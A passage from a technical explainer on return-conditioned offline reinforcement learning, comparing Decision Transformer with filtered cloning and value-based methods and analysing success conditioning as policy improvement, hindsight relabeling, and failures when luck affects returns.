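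On this kind of data, return conditioning scored about as well on average as imitating only the best tenth of it. This doesn't prove that the transformer was internally picking out the same runs, and the two methods' scores differed on individual datasets. The transformer scored 82.7 against 70.6 on the hopper's replay data, but 18.0 against 33.1 on the reaching arm's. Still, the averages give no reason to think it did more than copy a good subset of the data.

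Chen and colleagues object that filtering is unrealistic, because finding the best percentage requires test runs. This is a fair point, but someone using Decision Transformer also has to choose a target return.

On Atari, by contrast, Decision Transformer scored far higher than cloning the best 10% of the data on Breakout (267.5 against 28.5) and Pong (106.1 against 2.5). A tenth of the data is only about 50,000 steps, which is very little for learning to play from images. On all four games, cloning the best 10% did worse than cloning all the data. Decision Transformer could learn from all 500,000 steps and still favor the better play, which is the advantage that conditioning is supposed to have. The evidence for this advantage is limited to Breakout and Pong, however, since cloning all the data did about as well as Decision Transformer on the other two games.

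### A key, a door and late rewards

Value-based methods have trouble when the reward for an action comes much later, and Chen and colleagues tested this case with a task called Key-to-Door. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and arrives in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. All the training runs consist of random moves, and a random agent succeeds 3.1% of the time.

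| Training runs | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all runs | Cloning successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

Imitating random moves could raise the success rate from 3.1% to 94.6% because the successful runs are a biased sample of those moves. Each includes picking up the key, and the moves before that tend to lead toward it. CQL has to propagate the value of the key back through the whole empty room, which conditioning on a return label avoids.

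The last column shows that this advantage doesn't depend on the transformer or on conditioning. Cloning only the successful runs (probably about 300 in the larger dataset) worked just as well. The experiment is good evidence for using outcomes as labels, but not for choosing Decision Transformer over cloning filtered data.

The researchers also had a version of the model predict the return as the episode went on. Its estimated chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key or failed to, and its attention weights were concentrated around the key and the door. The model had evidently learned which events mattered. Such predictions could help judge a run in progress, but the standard model doesn't use them to choose actions.

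In a related test, the hopper received all of its reward at the last step of each run. Decision Transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 on the replay data and from 107.6 to 107.3 on the medium-expert data. CQL's scores on the same datasets fell from 48.6 to 2.0 and from 111.0 to 9.0. Filtered cloning uses only the total return, so its scores of 70.6 and 102.6 apply to both reward schedules. These results agree with the lander results for upside-down reinforcement learning.

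### Following the request and joining paths

A return-conditioned model should give a different policy for each target return, whereas a filter gives only one policy. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that the achieved return followed it closely on every task. On Pong and on the half-cheetah and walker replay data, the achieved return almost equaled the target.

The walker that Emmons and colleagues trained performed at only two levels, probably because its data came from two policies. A replay buffer, by contrast, contains runs from every stage of learning. In both cases, the model reproduced the levels of performance in its data.

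In a small demonstration, the researchers also looked for behavior that was missing from the data. They recorded 1,000 random walks of 10 steps on a network of 20 points and asked the model for the shortest path to a goal. Here the model chose its own target by predicting how likely each path length was, then multiplying that probability by

$$(T + 1 - k)^{10},$$

where k is the path length and T the maximum. The power of ten strongly favors short paths, but a path the model considers impossible still gets a probability of zero.

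The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. In 15.8% of cases, the path appeared in no training walk, so the model had joined pieces of different walks. This is called *stitching*, and a filter on whole runs isn't designed to do it. But the other 84% of paths were already part of some training walk. The rule for choosing short targets, which none of the main experiments used, also helped produce the short paths.

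### Was the transformer needed?

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a much simpler two-layer network that took the state and the return as input, but no history. It averaged 54.7 on locomotion, about the same as filtered cloning. On the same twelve datasets, which include purely random data, Decision Transformer averaged 57.0 and CQL 63.0.

The simple network still had to be larger than is usual in reinforcement learning, presumably because it had to represent bad policies as well as good ones. On some tasks it also needed dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorization. These requirements may explain why Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that return conditioning did no better than plain cloning on fixed data.

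All of these tasks gave the network the exact positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and one step of that information is usually enough to choose an action. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Atari result, where the model worked from images and lost most of its Breakout and Pong scores without a history.

The same study produced some of the clearest evidence that return conditioning does not reliably filter out low-return runs. In its maze tasks, a four-legged robot earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. Since the return is either 1 or 0, asking the model for a return of 1 should make it imitate the successful runs. On average across the four larger mazes, cloning the successful runs scored 35, the simple return-conditioned network scored 5, and Decision Transformer scored less than 1.

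Emmons and colleagues ran Decision Transformer there with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped. But their own network, which they did tune, also failed when conditioned on return. It scored 49 when they gave it the goal's location instead. They suggest that the spatial information helps the policy generalize. Using the goal's location also requires knowing what the reward is for, and a log of returns doesn't contain that information.

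Decision Transformer also did poorly on locomotion data from a random policy, where it averaged 3.9, compared with 10.1 for CQL and 2.6 for filtered cloning. All three scores are low, but CQL, a value-based method, could still learn a little from data that had no good runs for the other two methods to imitate.

### A controlled comparison with value-based learning

The 2021 Decision Transformer paper took many of its comparison scores from other publications. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) trained Decision Transformer, CQL and plain behavior cloning themselves, with five training runs for each result. They also included tasks in which simulated robot arms lift a cube or put a can in a bin, using data from an agent at various stages of learning.

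| Data | Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Locomotion | Only at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arms | Every step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arms | Only at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

CQL was better on locomotion with frequent rewards, which agrees with the rerun by Emmons and colleagues. Decision Transformer was much better everywhere else, and moving the rewards to the end of each episode hardly affected it.

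The amount and quality of the data also mattered. On the locomotion replay data, CQL reached its best score when trained on about the top 5% of runs, while Decision Transformer needed about the top 20%. Adding worse runs beyond that sometimes lowered CQL's score but never Decision Transformer's. When Bhargava and colleagues doubled the size of the datasets by adding random behavior, both methods' scores fell by less than 10% on average, though CQL's results varied far more between tasks. On Atari, training on five times as much data raised Decision Transformer's average score 2.5-fold, while using a larger network made little difference.

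The ranking reversed on human demonstrations, where plain cloning beat Decision Transformer on all eight mixtures of skilled and unskilled operators that Bhargava and colleagues tried. With the most skilled operator, cloning succeeded 91.3% of the time and Decision Transformer 83.1%. The researchers think the demonstrations were good enough to copy directly but too few for a sequence model. The return labels may also have contributed, because the reward in these datasets is fixed and comes at the end of the run, so a quick demonstration and a clumsy one get the same return.

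In a separate test on the locomotion data, Bhargava and colleagues found that cloning worked best when trained on the top 20% to 40% of runs. But their main comparison left out filtered cloning, which had posed the strongest challenge to Decision Transformer in 2021. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added it under the same conditions, with rewards only at the end. They trained a small ordinary network to clone the best 10% of the locomotion runs, or the successful runs for the robot arms. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on locomotion, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On the robot arms, it succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for Decision Transformer.

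These margins are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the result is closer to a tie than to a defeat. But the filtered network had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that a tie should be expected, because if the reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go just marks each trajectory as good or bad, and the filter already uses that information.

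Omori and colleagues also trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone. Its locomotion average dropped from 75.4 to 72.9, which suggests it had learned something from the worse runs. On the robot arms, however, its success rate rose from 86% to 91%. The benefit of keeping bad data was small and inconsistent, as it was in the robot comparison by Yan and colleagues. Omori and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer is rarely preferable for robots with exact state information. Their experiments don't cover images or very small datasets, where Decision Transformer had done best compared with filtering.

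### Return conditioning in 2026

Many newer transformers for control keep the sequence format but use something in addition to the return. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on the D4RL tasks. On the nine locomotion datasets, a return-conditioned transformer that keeps learning through practice averaged 75.6, close to the 2021 Decision Transformer. One that combines sequence modeling with a learned value function averaged 86.7. Another that models recent and distant history together reached 83.8, so value estimates aren't the only way to improve on the original.

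Ni and colleagues' method averaged 87.8. It replaces the return with a prediction of how the run will continue, because very different futures can have the same return. They also tested adaptation to reward functions absent from pretraining. Plain Decision Transformer averaged 66.6 in that test, and the full method averaged 87.3. Part of that gap comes from a value function that guides the adaptation, since the new method scored 80.4 without it.

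Zhou and Levine found the largest recent gap when they compared nine methods on 26 simulated manipulation tasks with long action sequences and rare rewards. All nine used the same learned value function, so the methods differed only in how they turned value estimates into a policy. The return-conditioned policy averaged 11 out of 100. Cloning only the actions with a positive advantage averaged 45, and the stronger of two methods that train a policy directly to maximize the estimated value averaged 62.

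This isn't a test of Decision Transformer itself, because the return-conditioned policy used an estimated return instead of the recorded one, had no history, and received the same request in every state. Kumar and colleagues also used the same request in every state, and found that conditioning on the advantage worked better. Zhou and Levine found the same when both policies used the same value function. The policy conditioned on the advantage averaged 49, more than four times the score of the return-conditioned one.

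## What policy does a request for a high score produce?

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it, training recovers the true frequency of each action among the recorded runs with the requested label. These frequencies are the conditioned policy, and Bayes' rule gives their exact relation to the behavior policy.

### The behavior policy, reweighted

Let π₀(a | s) be the behavior policy's probability of action a in state s, and let g be the requested return. The share of action a among the runs that passed through s and returned g is the probability of a and g together, divided by the probability of g. Brandfonbrener and colleagues rearrange this into

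$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Requesting a return multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that is above 1 if the action made that return more likely than usual. In the cup log, the operators entered the hall 40% of the time. Half of those runs returned 8, compared with 20% of all runs, so the factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the probability of entering the hall rises from 40% to 100%. An action that the behavior policy never took still has a probability of zero.

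For success conditioning, write Q(s, a) for the chance that a run succeeds after action a in state s, if the behavior policy makes all the later choices. V(s) is the average of Q over the behavior policy's actions, and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage. The success-conditioned policy π₊ is then

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

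Suppose the cup holds hot tea, and a run succeeds if the tea arrives within 5 minutes. The patio and living room routes are fast enough, but the corridor route takes 6 minutes, so 80 of the 100 runs succeed. From the kitchen, runs through the patio always succeed, and runs through the hall succeed half the time. Conditioning on success therefore raises the patio's probability from 60% to 60% × 1/0.8 = 75% and lowers the hall's from 40% to 25%. In the hall, it raises the living room's probability from 50% to 100%.

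The new policy always delivers on time. It also enters the hall less often than the operators did, although the hall is now as reliable as the patio. This is because the factor for the hall reflects how the operators acted after entering it, and they took the slow corridor half the time.

### A trust region that nobody chose

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asked whether this reweighting solves any optimization problem. It does, and the problem resembles those behind standard algorithms such as PPO. *Trust-region* methods maximize an estimate of how much a new policy π would improve on the old one, while limiting how far it moves, because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. The usual estimate is

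$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where d(s) is the average number of visits to state s per run under the old policy. It credits the new policy for choosing better actions, but ignores that those actions may lead it to different states.

For success conditioning, the *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the policy moves in a state:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

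The limit on this movement comes from a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*:

$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

This is the variance of the success rate across the behavior policy's actions, divided by the square of the average success rate. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. It is zero if all the actions succeed equally often, or if the behavior policy always takes the same action.

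Russo proved that π₊ has the highest L of any policy whose total chi-squared movement is at most the total action-influence. Both totals weight each state by how often successful runs visit it. The proof uses the Bayes formula, by which the proportional change in each action's probability equals A(s, a)/V(s), the action's relative advantage. For a given amount of movement, L is highest when the proportional changes are a positive constant multiple of the relative advantages, and for π₊ the two are equal.

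The theorem is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the limit is exactly as large as the change that success conditioning makes. The more useful result is an identity that holds separately in every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = I(s).$$

The left side is the relative improvement from choosing this one action with the new policy and all later actions with the old one. It equals both the size of the policy change and the action-influence.

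Russo's example is a choice between two levers. Lever 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and lever 2 with probability 0.505, and the behavior policy pulls each half the time. The average success rate is 0.5, so the formula gives a new policy that pulls lever 1 with probability 0.495 and lever 2 with probability 0.505.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | (0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 − 0.5) / 0.5 | 0.0001 |
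| Size of policy change | 0.005²/0.5 + 0.005²/0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Action-influence | 0.5 × (0.005/0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.005/0.5)² | 0.0001 |

The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling lever 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. A method that estimated each lever's success rate from enough data would close all of it.

The tea robot improved much more, from 80% to 100%, because its actions fully determine the outcome. With the levers, the outcome is mostly chance, so knowing that a pull succeeded gives almost no information about which lever was pulled.

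### It cannot hurt, but it may barely help

None of the three quantities can be negative, so in every state the new policy's choice is on average at least as good as the old policy's, if the old policy makes all later choices. The same argument applies to each later choice, so the new policy is also at least as good when it makes every choice. The relative gain in the chance of success from any state is at least I(s), so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

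When conditioning on a high score fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged, whereas a value-based method can fail by choosing an action whose value it overestimates. A nearly unchanged policy is also easy to detect. Russo suggests running the old and new models on the recorded successful runs and measuring the chi-squared divergence between their action probabilities, which requires no new trials.

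That measurement gives the gain predicted by L, which can differ from the actual gain. For the tea robot, the action-influence is about 0.094 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall, and a quarter of the successful runs visit the hall. The predicted relative gain is 0.094 + 0.25 × 1, or about 34%, but the actual relative gain is 25%, from 80% to 100%. The prediction is too high because the new policy visits the hall less often than the old one. Russo leaves open how well the measurement works in large-scale training.

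If a single round achieves little, one can collect data with the new policy and condition again. For the two levers, each exact round multiplies the odds of pulling lever 2 by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the policy would pull it 90% of the time after 110 rounds. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) studied an older algorithm that imitates actions in proportion to the return that followed them. Its update has the same form, π₀Q/V, but Q and V measure positive returns instead of chances of success. They proved that repeating the exact update converges to the best possible policy.

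Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, which only approximate the update. With finite data, a good but rare action may not appear in any successful run. A policy fitted closely to those runs may then stop taking that action, and later rounds can't bring it back. Russo notes that success conditioning doesn't force exploration and could stall on a poor policy.

### Rare actions stay rare

Since the chi-squared divergence divides by the old probability, it heavily penalizes adding probability to an action that the behavior policy rarely took. The more common measure in reinforcement learning is the *KL divergence*,

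$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

which is more permissive. Let δ be a rare action's original probability. Russo proved that under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a policy can give this action is of order √δ. Under a fixed KL limit it is of order 1/log(1/δ), which is much larger when δ is small. For an action with a probability of one in a million and a limit of 1, the ceilings are about 0.1% under chi-squared and 9.5% under KL.

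Success conditioning may stay far below its ceiling because the Bayes formula multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, which is at most 1/V since Q can't exceed 1. If the behavior policy succeeds half the time, even an action that always succeeds only doubles in probability, for example from one in a million to two in a million. The factor can be much larger where success is rare. In the Key-to-Door task, random moves succeeded 3.1% of the time, so at the start of a run a single round could multiply an action's probability by up to 32. This may be part of why imitating successful runs worked so well there.

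Removing an action that the behavior policy often took produces a much smaller divergence. Russo considers three actions with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Moving all of the second action's probability to the first gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.98. TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that PPO approximates, uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one, which becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action completely. Success conditioning can therefore make behavior much less varied while keeping it close to the data.

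### Refresh the data often enough and it becomes policy gradient

*REINFORCE*, which Williams published in 1992, is the basic *policy-gradient* algorithm. It runs the current policy, then changes the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the success rate ρ, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

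where R is the reward for the run. In this basic version, failed runs contribute nothing. Successful runs contribute the same term as in behavior cloning, the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded actions. Dividing by ρ turns the average over all runs into an average over successful ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, R = 1\Big] = \frac{1}{\rho}\nabla_\theta\,\rho.$$

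The left side is the direction of a training step that imitates the successful runs. As long as the policy being trained is the one that produced the data, this step has the same direction as a REINFORCE step and differs only in length. Collecting new runs after every step therefore makes success conditioning the same as REINFORCE with a different step size.

Taking many steps on the same data moves the model toward π₊, which depends only on the policy that produced the data, so the later steps are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current policy. Reusing data can be an advantage in practice, because producing and checking new runs often takes far more work than another training step. For yes-or-no outcomes, then, imitating success and directly optimizing it differ only in the number of training steps between rounds of data collection.

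The factor 1/ρ doesn't matter with only one task, but it does when a language model trains on many questions. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that REINFORCE maximizes the average chance of a correct answer. Sampling until some answers are correct and imitating only those instead maximizes the average logarithm of that chance. The logarithm gives more weight to hard questions. A question the model gets right 1% of the time has a weight of 100, and one it gets right half the time has a weight of 2.

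Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer the logarithm, because a flexible enough model would learn to always answer correctly either way. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the logarithm is the more principled objective, because supervised learning already uses it for right-or-wrong predictions. Its method averages the gradient over only the successful answers instead of all sampled answers, which moves the objective closer to the logarithm as the number of samples grows. The method did better than two standard algorithms on all the tasks and models tested. On mathematical reasoning, it was up to 20 times more sample-efficient at test time than GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models to reason. So the choice of weights seems to matter in practice, even if the ideal solution is the same.

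### Exponential weights and the Bayesian reading

Developers often fine-tune language models with *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning, which maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here x is a complete text, r(x) is its reward, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

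$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential weighting that Kumar and colleagues applied to returns.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the original model as a prior belief, the exponential term as evidence, and the result as an updated belief. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tie. They argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce varied text.

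Success conditioning fits the same formula. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is acceptable, and β is 1, the exponential turns the reward back into that probability, and the formula gives the original model conditioned on acceptability. The two methods therefore differ in what they use as the reward and in whether β is adjustable.

Suppose the reward for each of Russo's levers is its success rate. The exponential weights of the two levers then differ by a factor of exp(0.01/β). With β = 0.5, this factor is about 1.02, the same as for success conditioning. With β = 0.001, it is about 22,000, so the policy almost always pulls lever 2, which is the right choice if the success rates are correct. If someone had estimated the rates from too little data and got their order wrong, the policy with β = 0.001 would almost always pull the worse lever. Reweighting by the mistaken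 rates would lower the success rate by only 0.00005.

Value-based algorithms that apply exponential weights to single actions face the same risk because they have to estimate Q. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the form π₀ exp(Q/η), where η plays the role of β, in several current algorithms, including relatives of the game-playing system MuZero. The paper's alternative shrinks an action's estimated advantage when the estimate is uncertain. Success conditioning avoids the problem because it never estimates Q, but it has no setting for making a larger change when the evidence is good.

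Exact success conditioning can also change a model more than KL-regularized optimization does. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly half the time and a checker judges each answer from its text alone. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1, the best KL-regularized policy is correct e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% of the time. Exact success conditioning makes the model correct 100% of the time.

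### What the guarantee leaves out

No real training run would raise accuracy from 50% to 100% in one round like this. To match π₊, the network would need to know, at each word, how likely every possible continuation is to end in a correct answer. Russo gives a bound for a policy π̂ that only approximates π₊:

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

Here Δ is the extra imitation loss per run compared with π₊. M compares how often the successful recorded runs visit each state with how often π₊ visits it. In text generation M is 1, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text.

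Even then, a low imitation loss is weak evidence of success on long answers. In the example above, conditioning doubles the probability of each correct answer, so a model that has learned nothing from the successes has a Δ of log 2, or about 0.69. Over a 1,000-word answer, the difference between being right half the time and always being right is an average loss of about 0.0007 per word, so small fitting errors could hide most of the improvement.

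The guarantee also requires the label to be the true objective. For objectives that aren't yes-or-no, Russo scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A higher chance of success then means a higher expected return, so the guarantee still holds. It doesn't cover requests for a particular return or for any return above a threshold. Such requests can favor luck or a flawed measure of quality.

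However, the size of the improvement depends on how returns are scaled. In the original cup example, if the scale maps a return of 4 to 0 and a return of 8 to 1, one round raises the average return from 5.4 to about 6.7. If it maps 0 to 0 and 10 to 1, the average rises to only about 5.7. The second scale makes all the runs look fairly successful, which lowers the action-influence even though the robot hasn't changed.

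Finally, the improvement is relative to whatever produced the data. If a skilled and an unskilled operator both contributed data, a policy can perform better than their average and still be worse than the skilled operator.

### Why relabeling across many goals can do harm

This last limit matters most for hindsight relabeling, where the data comes from a policy that was pursuing many goals. Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of relabeling and imitation into two steps. The first pools the runs from all goals, which averages their policies. The second reweights the pooled policy by how likely each action was to reach a given goal. The reweighting is the Bayes formula again and can only help, but the averaging can undo what the agent had already learned.

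A simplified version of one of their tests shows how. An agent receives a request for goal A or goal B, with equal probability, and then chooses between two actions. Action 1 reaches A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Action 2 reaches B 40% of the time and otherwise reaches neither. The agent starts with the best possible policy, which takes action 1 when asked for A and action 2 when asked for B.

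After pooling, each action makes up half of the data. Among the runs that reached B, action 1 has a share of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 43%, because it often reached B by accident when the agent was trying to reach A. The relabeled policy therefore takes action 1 in 43% of requests for B, and its success rate falls. If the agent collects new data and repeats the process, the rate keeps falling:

| Rounds of relabeling | How often it takes action 2 when asked for B | Success at B |
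|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| Many | Almost never | About 30% |

This is consistent with Russo's result. In the first round, the new policy reaches B 35.7% of the time, compared with 35% for the pooled policy. But the agent's existing policy for B already reached it 40% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues call the comparison with the pooled policy "apples-to-oranges". More data or a larger network wouldn't prevent the drop from 40%, because it occurs even when the agent imitates the data perfectly.

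The averaging is harmless when runs toward different goals pass through different states, and it can help when similar goals require similar actions. It hurts when goals share states but require different actions. In a simple navigation task with two goals, Eysenbach and colleagues requested one goal nine times as often as the other. With standard relabeling, the policy learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because the pooled data mostly showed how to reach the common goal.

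If only one goal matters, the solution is to request only that goal when collecting data. There is then nothing to average, and exact repeated updates lead to the best policy for it. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to imitate the pooled data without a goal label, and use it to cancel the averaging:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, e) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\pi_0(a \mid s, e).$$

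Here e is the goal, π is the relabeled policy, π_N is the policy without a goal label, and π₀ is the agent's previous policy for that goal. In the example with two actions, the agent would keep taking action 2 for goal B. The proof that the method converges close to the best policy also requires discarding runs that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. The main experiments omit this step because it proved unnecessary in practice.

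The correction made almost no difference on the goal-reaching tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used, with a median improvement of 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common than others, and 62% when they made some goals much more common. They suggest that the original tasks may be accidentally easy for relabeling because their actions and goals are close to evenly distributed, which may not be true of real problems.

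## Why does asking for a high return go wrong when luck matters?

In the cup house, the same action always has the same result, so a robot that copies the best runs also gets their return. Suppose instead that a party fills the living room half the time, and crossing it then takes 11 minutes instead of 1. The operators can't see this from the hall, so they choose routes as often as before. Their 100 runs now look like this:

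| Route | Runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Patio | 60 | 5 |
| Hall, then empty living room | 10 | 8 |
| Hall, then crowded living room | 10 | −2 |
| Hall, then corridor | 20 | 4 |

All ten runs that returned 8 went through the living room, so a robot asked for 8 always goes that way. The room is crowded on half its trips, so the robot averages 3, which is worse than the operators' average of 4.4 and worse than always taking either of the other routes.

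A high return is evidence of both a good choice and good luck. The robot can copy what the operators did in the runs that returned 8, but it can't control whether the living room is empty.

### Gambling when a safe action pays the same

The robot could get the requested 8 only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives an example where the same error occurs even though a safe action guarantees the requested return. An agent chooses once among three actions, which appear equally often in the recorded data. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble averages −5 and never returns exactly 1.

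Among the runs that returned 1, the share that took the first gamble is

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17, even though it could get 1 every time by never gambling.

This is the exact conditioned policy, so more data doesn't help. The log includes the losing gambles, but under different labels, so every gamble in the runs labeled 1 is a winning one.

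*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. One action has a 1% chance of returning 100, and another always returns 10. A policy conditioned on 100, the highest return in the data, takes the first action and averages about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that, in a random environment, conditioning on a high return favors actions whose best outcomes are high, even if other actions have higher average returns.

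### How far short can the result fall?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the return someone requests and the average return that the ideal conditioned policy earns:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- f(s₁) is the return requested in the starting state s₁, and the left side averages it over starting states. After each step, the request falls by the reward just received, as in Decision Transformer.
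- J(π_f) is the average return of the policy that acts on these requests.
- ε is a limit on randomness. In every state, each action has a usual result, and the chance of any other reward or next state is at most ε.
- α is the return coverage. From every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the requested return with a probability of at least α.
- H is the number of steps in a run. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H.

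If nothing is random, ε is 0 and the policy earns the requested return, provided that return occurs in the data. With ten steps, a maximum return of 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If only 1% of runs earn the requested return (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

Asking for a rare return is a problem because accidents may account for most of the runs that achieved it. If an accident happens in 1% of runs and the requested return also occurs in 1% of runs, every run with that return could be the result of an accident.

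Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three one-step examples to show that the limit can't be much tighter. With ε = 0.01, a request for a return of 1 has these results:

| Actions in the data | What the conditioned policy does | Average return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action pays 1 with a 1% chance | Takes it | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A always pays 0.99, and B pays 1 with a 1% chance; the data has equal amounts of each | Always takes B | 0.01 | 0.99 |
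| A pays 1 with a 99% chance but makes up 1% of the data; B pays 1 with a 1% chance and makes up 99% | Takes each half the time | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In the first example, the agent has no better choice, and the only problem is that it earns far less than requested. In the second, it makes nearly the worst choice available, but lowering the request to 0.99 would fix this.

In the third example, no requested return reliably leads to action A, the better choice. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 took A, and 99 of them got a return of 1. The other 9,900 took action B, and 99 of those also got a return of 1. B almost always fails, but the data contains so many B runs that the lucky ones make up half of all runs with a return of 1. Requesting 1 therefore leads to B about half the time. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that leads to B almost every time.

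Filtering, which clones only the successful runs, has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues simulated versions of this third example with 1,000 recorded choices, varying how reliable A was. In every version, return conditioning and filtering both chose the two actions equally often.

### When does conditioning make the policy worse?

The third example, though a failure, is consistent with the guarantee that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. The behavior policy earned only about 0.02 on average, and conditioning made it 25 times better but still far from the best policy. A second round of exact conditioning, using data from the new policy, would produce a policy that takes action A 99% of the time.

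In the second example, the data averages a return of 0.5, but asking for 1 lowers the average to 0.01. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the label "returned exactly 1" counts 0.99 as a failure, just like 0, so it doesn't match the true objective. In the third example, a return of 1 really is success because the only other possible return is 0.

Russo calls a label like this a *proxy* for the true objective and compares it with the faithful label, the one that uses scaled returns as chances of success. In the cup house with the party, let a return of −2 become 0 and a return of 8 become 1. The choice of label then has a large effect:

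| What the robot conditions on | How often it takes the patio | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (behavior cloning) | 60% | 4.4 |
| The faithful success label | 66% | 4.5 |
| A return of at least 5 | 86% | 4.7 |
| A return of exactly 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| A return of exactly 8 | 0% | 3.0 |

The faithful label is safe but changes little. Although a threshold of 5 is a proxy, it does better because it separates the routes more sharply. Requesting 8 separates them even more sharply but favors a worse route.

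Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. In any state, compare the improvement from choosing one action with the proxy-conditioned policy to the improvement from choosing it with the faithfully conditioned one:

$$\frac{\text{improvement with the proxy}}{\text{improvement with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\;\operatorname{Corr}(A, \tilde A).$$

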